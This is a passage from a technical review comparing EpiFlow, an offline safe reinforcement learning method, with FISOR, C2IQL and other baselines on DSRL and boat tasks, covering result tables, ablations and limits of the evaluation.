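$R_\pi$ is the policy's average return per episode, and $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task. A policy has a negative score if its average return is below $R_{\min}$. $C_\pi$ is the average total cost per episode, which here counts violations, and $\kappa$ is the cost limit. By convention, a policy is safe if $C$ is below 1.

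Tayal and colleagues use a cost limit of 10, so a normalised cost of 0.1 means one violation per episode on average. A policy that commits nine violations in every episode still counts as safe. The benchmark checks an expected-cost constraint, while EpiFlow aims for no violations. Only a cost of exactly zero shows that no test episode contained a violation.

The limits also vary between papers. On the Bullet tasks, *FAWAC* (2024) averages its results over limits of 10, 20 and 40, and other papers use 5 or 10. The same normalised cost can therefore represent very different numbers of violations.

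Tayal and colleagues tested EpiFlow on 16 of the 38 DSRL tasks and on the boat task described earlier. For each task, they drew 500 safe starting states at random and ran every method from them, with five training seeds. For the boat task, they built their own dataset of 2,500 trajectories of 400 steps each, in which the boat steers at random.

### How the rival methods treat the constraint

BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag are Lagrangian versions of two offline algorithms that keep the policy close to the recorded actions. They learn an estimate of the total cost and subtract it from the objective, weighted by a multiplier that a PID rule adjusts. According to Liu and colleagues, the difficulty is estimating the cost accurately. If the estimate is too low, the penalty almost disappears, and if it is too high, the policy becomes needlessly cautious.

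Constraints penalised Q-learning (CPQ) deliberately overestimates the cost of unfamiliar actions. As *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains, CPQ then updates the reward value using only actions whose estimated cost is acceptable. This can leave the policy with very little to learn from.

COptiDICE works with visit frequencies, as the linear programme for constrained MDPs does. It estimates how to reweight the recorded transitions to maximise their return within the cost limit, then derives a policy from the reweighted data.

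C2IQL extends implicit Q-learning to expected-cost constraints. Its policy takes the cost limit as an input, so one policy can serve several limits. The limit applies to undiscounted total cost, so an additional network converts discounted cost estimates into undiscounted totals.

FISOR enforces a state-wise constraint. It learns a safety value from the data with an expectile loss and the kind of discounting that Fisac and colleagues introduced. According to *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), in states that look safe, FISOR maximises return subject to staying safe, and elsewhere it minimises the worst future violation. It learns the reward value separately and has no return threshold.

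V-OCBF, from a group that includes all three EpiFlow authors, is a safety filter based on a control barrier function. According to *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), it learns both the barrier function and a model of the dynamics from the dataset, then corrects proposed actions by solving a small optimisation problem.

### High returns on some tasks, very low ones on others

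The table gives the normalised reward of each method, with the normalised cost in brackets.

| Task | EpiFlow | FISOR | C2IQL | COptiDICE | BCQ-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 0.82 (0) | 0.73 (0.86) | 0.66 (2.36) | 0.51 (1.72) | 0.65 (1.89) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.93 (0) | 0.77 (0) | 1.02 (25.2) | 0.61 (0) | 1.06 (58.5) |
| Ant | 0.81 (0) | 0.65 (0) | 1.00 (9.6) | 1.00 (13.3) | 1.00 (7.4) |
| Hopper | 0.15 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.16) | 0.16 (3.2) | 0.16 (7.9) | 0.72 (19.8) |
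| Walker2D | 0.10 (0.10) | 0.09 (0.25) | 0.21 (3.1) | 0.14 (3.8) | 0.78 (3.5) |
| Swimmer | −0.04 (0) | −0.07 (0.10) | 0.45 (33.6) | 0.68 (38.7) | 0.58 (29.1) |
| CarButton1 | −0.14 (0.07) | −0.27 (0.44) | 0.09 (8.56) | −0.11 (3.03) | 0.01 (5.27) |
| CarGoal1 | 0.02 (0.01) | 0.02 (0.02) | 0.02 (0.06) | 0.41 (2.04) | 0.46 (2.98) |
| CarPush1 | 0.22 (0.06) | 0.10 (0.24) | 0.10 (1.02) | 0.21 (1.75) | 0.24 (1.37) |

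EpiFlow does best on the boat, HalfCheetah and Ant. C2IQL gets slightly more reward on HalfCheetah, but has about 252 violations per episode. On the boat, V-OCBF is the only other method without violations, and its reward is 0.59.

V-OCBF is at least as safe as EpiFlow on all nine tasks, but its returns are lower, such as 0.43 on HalfCheetah and 0.30 on Ant.

A policy can also keep its cost low without doing anything useful. On Ant, both CPQ and BEAR-Lag have zero violations and a reward of −1.01, far below the worst recorded episode. EpiFlow's rewards are never that low, but they are only 0.15 on Hopper, 0.10 on Walker2D and 0.02 on CarGoal1, and they are negative on Swimmer and CarButton1. On Walker2D it also averages one violation per episode, so its policy there has neither a good return nor state-wise safety.

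### The Run tasks and the price of zero violations

In Bullet Safety Gym's four Run tasks, an agent must move quickly along a corridor without crossing its edges or exceeding a speed limit. EpiFlow has the highest returns among the methods with zero violations. But C2IQL has higher returns than EpiFlow on three of the four tasks, and its cost stays under the benchmark's limit. On Ant-Run, its reward is 0.67, compared with 0.33 for EpiFlow.

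The ranking depends on whether the operator tolerates any violations. Under DSRL's convention, both methods count as safe on those three tasks, and C2IQL ranks higher because it earns more reward. Under a state-wise constraint, C2IQL's violations rule it out. An operator might reasonably accept a few violations for twice the reward if each one means briefly exceeding a speed limit, but the difference in reward is irrelevant if a violation means hitting a person.

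Tayal and colleagues highlight the method with the lowest cost on each task and use reward only to break ties. This suits the problem they set out to solve, but it can favour a worse policy when no method reaches zero cost. On CarButton1, V-OCBF (cost 0.05, reward −0.45) ranks first, ahead of EpiFlow (cost 0.07, reward −0.14), although the difference in cost is smaller than the variation between training runs.

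Allowing a few violations can raise reward substantially. Wang and Zhang's method, MoViL, reaches a reward of 0.61 on Ant-Run at a normalised cost of 0.06, or 0.6 violations per episode. Its reward is close to C2IQL's and nearly double EpiFlow's.

### Newer methods and uneven baselines

Keswani and colleagues tested their own method, FOCAL, on many of the same tasks and also used a cost limit of 10 for Safety Gymnasium. FOCAL divides states into safe and unsafe, as FISOR does, but generates actions with a variational autoencoder (a network that turns a short random code into an action) instead of a slower diffusion model. It also varies its actions less when the estimated danger is high. FOCAL took 1.43 seconds to run 1,000 steps of Walker2D, compared with about 18 seconds for FISOR.

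The next table sets FISOR's results in the two papers beside those of EpiFlow and FOCAL.

| Task | FISOR, Tayal and colleagues | FISOR, Keswani and colleagues | EpiFlow | FOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.77 (0) | 0.89 (0) | 0.93 (0) | 0.95 (0) |
| Ant | 0.65 (0) | 0.89 (0) | 0.81 (0) | 0.81 (0) |
| Hopper | 0.02 (0.16) | 0.14 (0.55) | 0.15 (0.05) | 0.83 (0) |
| Walker2D | 0.09 (0.25) | 0.57 (0.97) | 0.10 (0.10) | 0.72 (0.42) |
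| Swimmer | −0.07 (0.10) | −0.04 (0) | −0.04 (0) | 0.13 (0) |
| CarButton1 | −0.27 (0.44) | −0.02 (0.26) | −0.14 (0.07) | −0.01 (0.72) |
| CarGoal1 | 0.02 (0.02) | 0.49 (0.83) | 0.02 (0.01) | 0.61 (0.80) |

FISOR earns more reward on all seven tasks in Keswani and colleagues' tests than in Tayal and colleagues'. With the higher figures, EpiFlow's reward lead on HalfCheetah shrinks from 0.16 to 0.04, and FISOR is ahead on Ant. EpiFlow still has clearly lower cost on four tasks. It isn't obvious which set of figures is right, because the papers may differ in starting states and training settings, and Keswani and colleagues used only 20 test episodes for each of three training runs. But the size of EpiFlow's advantage over FISOR is much less certain than Tayal and colleagues' results alone suggest.

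FOCAL scores 0.83 on Hopper without a violation, so the low return there isn't necessary for safety. On Walker2D, Keswani and colleagues report a reward of 0.75 at a cost of 0.12 for the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), a sequence model that receives a target return and a target cost. CDT's cost is about the same as EpiFlow's, and its reward is more than seven times as high.

An even simpler method, BC-Safe, does well on Walker2D. Liu and colleagues trained a policy to imitate only the recorded episodes that met the cost limit, without a value function or multiplier. It scored 0.79 at a normalised cost of 0.04, averaged over three limits. Tayal and colleagues don't compare EpiFlow with BC-Safe or CDT, although both are standard DSRL baselines.

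CarGoal1 shows more of a real trade-off between reward and safety. FOCAL earns a reward of 0.61 but averages about eight violations per episode, whereas EpiFlow averages 0.1 violations and earns almost no reward.

MoViL instead learns which states are safe by starting with all states that aren't failures and removing states in rounds. After round $k$, the remaining states should be those from which the agent can stay safe for $k$ more steps. The training targets are always 0 or 1, so the effect of a distant failure doesn't shrink as it does with discounted margins. When the system runs, a second network checks each proposed action and replaces it if it looks unsafe.

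Wang and Zhang's method, MoViL, kept the average cost within a limit of 10 on all 17 Bullet and MetaDrive tasks. Much of its return came from imitation, as with BC-Safe. MoViL's proposals come from a policy that imitates the fifth of the low-cost episodes with the highest returns. On the Bullet tasks, this policy on its own had a higher average return than the full method, and its average cost was just within the limit.

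Other recent methods change the problem. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) extends reachability to positive cost budgets and removes unsafe actions without online samples. *DexDICE* (2026) trains without rewards or costs, using ten safe episodes, ten high-return episodes and the unlabelled rest of the dataset. It meets the cost limit on 31 of 38 tasks in a modified version of DSRL.

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) deals with datasets that contain no violations. With EpiFlow's usual margins, every state in such a dataset would have a margin of 25, so EpiFlow could not learn what to avoid. The 2026 method therefore uses a description of the constraint in addition to the data.

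### FISOR with EpiFlow's policy

EpiFlow differs from FISOR in both its value function and its policy. To separate the effects of these two differences, Tayal and colleagues built FISOR-FM, which combines FISOR's safety value with EpiFlow's flow-matching policy.

| Task | FISOR | FISOR-FM | EpiFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 0.73 (0.86) | 0.74 (0.13) | 0.82 (0) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.77 (0) | 0.84 (0) | 0.93 (0) |
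| Walker2D | 0.09 (0.25) | 0.10 (0.11) | 0.10 (0.10) |
| CarButton1 | −0.27 (0.44) | −0.23 (0.33) | −0.14 (0.07) |
| CarPush1 | 0.10 (0.24) | 0.13 (0.19) | 0.22 (0.06) |

EpiFlow achieves a higher return than FISOR-FM on seven of nine tasks and ties on the other two. Its cost is also lower on seven tasks and equal on two. On the boat task, most of the safety improvement comes from the new policy, and most of the return improvement comes from the new value function. On CarButton1 and CarPush1, the value function contributes more than the policy to both improvements.

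This is the best evidence that EpiFlow's value function helps, because the policy model is the same. It is weaker evidence for the return threshold, because FISOR's value function also differs in other ways, including the size of the margins. According to Keswani and colleagues, FISOR assigns −1 to safe states and 25 to violations, with positive numbers meaning danger. With the signs reversed, that is 1 for safe states and −25 for violations, whereas EpiFlow uses 25 and −1.

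The effect on an expectile is large. Suppose a share $p$ of the recorded actions in some state is safe and the rest lead straight to failure. Ignoring discounting, the 0.9-expectile with FISOR's margins is zero when

$$0.9 \times p \times 1 = 0.1 \times (1-p) \times 25,$$

which gives $p = 0.74$. Nearly three quarters of the recorded actions must be safe before the state counts as safe. The earlier figure for EpiFlow's margins was 0.44%.

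FISOR's margins also reduce an error caused by Fisac and colleagues' discounting, which can make a doomed state look safe when failure is far enough away. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the failure must be at least 325 steps away for this to happen, compared with 4 steps for the earlier margins of 25 and −1.

Wang and Zhang's measurements fit this calculation. They used a simulated car with a limited turning rate, for which a grid solver can compute the true safe set. FISOR accepted no unsafe states but rejected 5.5% of the safe ones. MoViL rejected 0.6% of the safe states and accepted 0.4% of the unsafe ones.

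If FISOR-FM keeps FISOR's original margins, some of EpiFlow's advantage may come from its margins of 25 and −1 rather than from the threshold. Training FISOR-FM with EpiFlow's margins would help settle this.

### Expectile, penalty weight and policy model

In the first version of their paper, Tayal and colleagues varied the expectile parameter $\tau$ (default 0.9) and the penalty weight $\lambda$ (default 0.25) on the boat task.

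| Setting | Average return | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau = 0.5$ | −485.9 | 88.9% |
| $\tau = 0.7$ | −492.4 | 98.9% |
| $\tau = 0.8$ | −496.0 | 99.9% |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | −483.6 | 87.9% |
| default | −496.1 | 100% |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | −511.0 | 100% |
| $\lambda = 1$ | −616.2 | 100% |

Raising $\tau$ from 0.5 to 0.9 removed all violations and lowered return by only about 10, which is less than 0.01 on the normalised scale. This is a little surprising, because in the three-route example a low $\tau$ made the learned threshold too low and the drone too cautious, but here it made the boat less safe. Tayal and colleagues suggest that averaging gives too little weight to safety-critical regions, which are rare in the data. The random steering in the dataset probably matters too. With $\tau = 0.5$, the values are estimates for a boat that keeps steering at random after the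 current action, so they are a poor guide to what a competent controller could do.

Changing the penalty weight $\lambda$ has the effects the theory predicts. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the learned value responds less to the threshold, the estimated $z^*$ is too high in many states, and 12% of runs contain a violation. With $\lambda = 1$, every run is safe, but the normalised reward is lower by about 0.07. The default is the smallest tested weight that gave no violations in any run on this task.

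The current version of the paper compares three ways to turn the values into a policy on the boat task. Flow matching averaged a return of −496 and a diffusion model averaged −585, both with zero cost. Weighted imitation without a generative model averaged a return of −717 and a cost of 18.6. On the normalised scale, the diffusion version scores about 0.77, still above FISOR's 0.73. The epigraph value therefore works with more than one policy model, but a policy that is too simple can lose all of the value's safety benefit.

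The weight $\alpha$ on the penalty that keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour also affects safety. On HalfCheetah, EpiFlow had no violations with $\alpha$ at 0.01 or 0.1, but its cost rose to 0.04 at 1 and 0.05 at 10, while the reward hardly changed. FISOR-FM showed the same pattern. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a large $\alpha$ kept the drone on the direct route.

In the first version, Tayal and colleagues also added random noise to the executed actions on the boat, HalfCheetah and Ant. The noise had a standard deviation of 5%, 10% or 20% of the largest allowed action. Small and moderate noise raised the cost only slightly, and the return worsened more than safety did. This tests how EpiFlow handles errors in carrying out actions during deployment, but it doesn't show whether EpiFlow can learn from data in which the dynamics themselves are random.

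### From the simulator to a real machine

All these results come from simulation, and they provide little evidence about random environments. EpiFlow assumes deterministic dynamics, and its tests leave out the MetaDrive tasks, in which other traffic makes the next state hard to predict. Earlier calculations showed that its expectile loss can accept manoeuvres that often fail when outcomes are random. Driving data would be a natural way to test how much this matters.

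The safety signal is also crude on the Safety Gymnasium tasks, where the margin takes only two values. The boat's margin is its distance to the nearest obstacle. The boat is one of EpiFlow's clearest successes, but Tayal and colleagues don't also train it with a two-valued margin, so it's unknown how much the more detailed signal helped.

The learned policy has no formal safety certificate. The first version of the paper describes the learned values as empirical safety certificates that apply within the range of the data, and leaves formal verification to future work. Even if a controller completes 500 independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6% at the 95% confidence level. That bound applies only to starting states and conditions like those in the test.

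A user who has only a dataset would also have trouble choosing the settings. Tayal and colleagues found that $\lambda = 0.1$ was unsafe and $\lambda = 0.25$ was safe by running both policies in a simulator. Without one, the user would have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether $\hat V$ changes with $z$, or test on the real machine. Tayal and colleagues recommend tuning $\lambda$ between roughly 0.1 and 0.5, but that range includes a value that led to violations in 12% of runs on the boat task.

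Nobody outside the original team appears to have published a test of EpiFlow. Two papers from November 2026, one by Keswani and colleagues and the other by Wang and Zhang, did not include it among their baselines. The code is public, so another group could run EpiFlow, BC-Safe, CDT and FOCAL from the same starting states with the same cost limit. Hopper and Walker2D would be the most informative tasks, because the reported returns differ most there.
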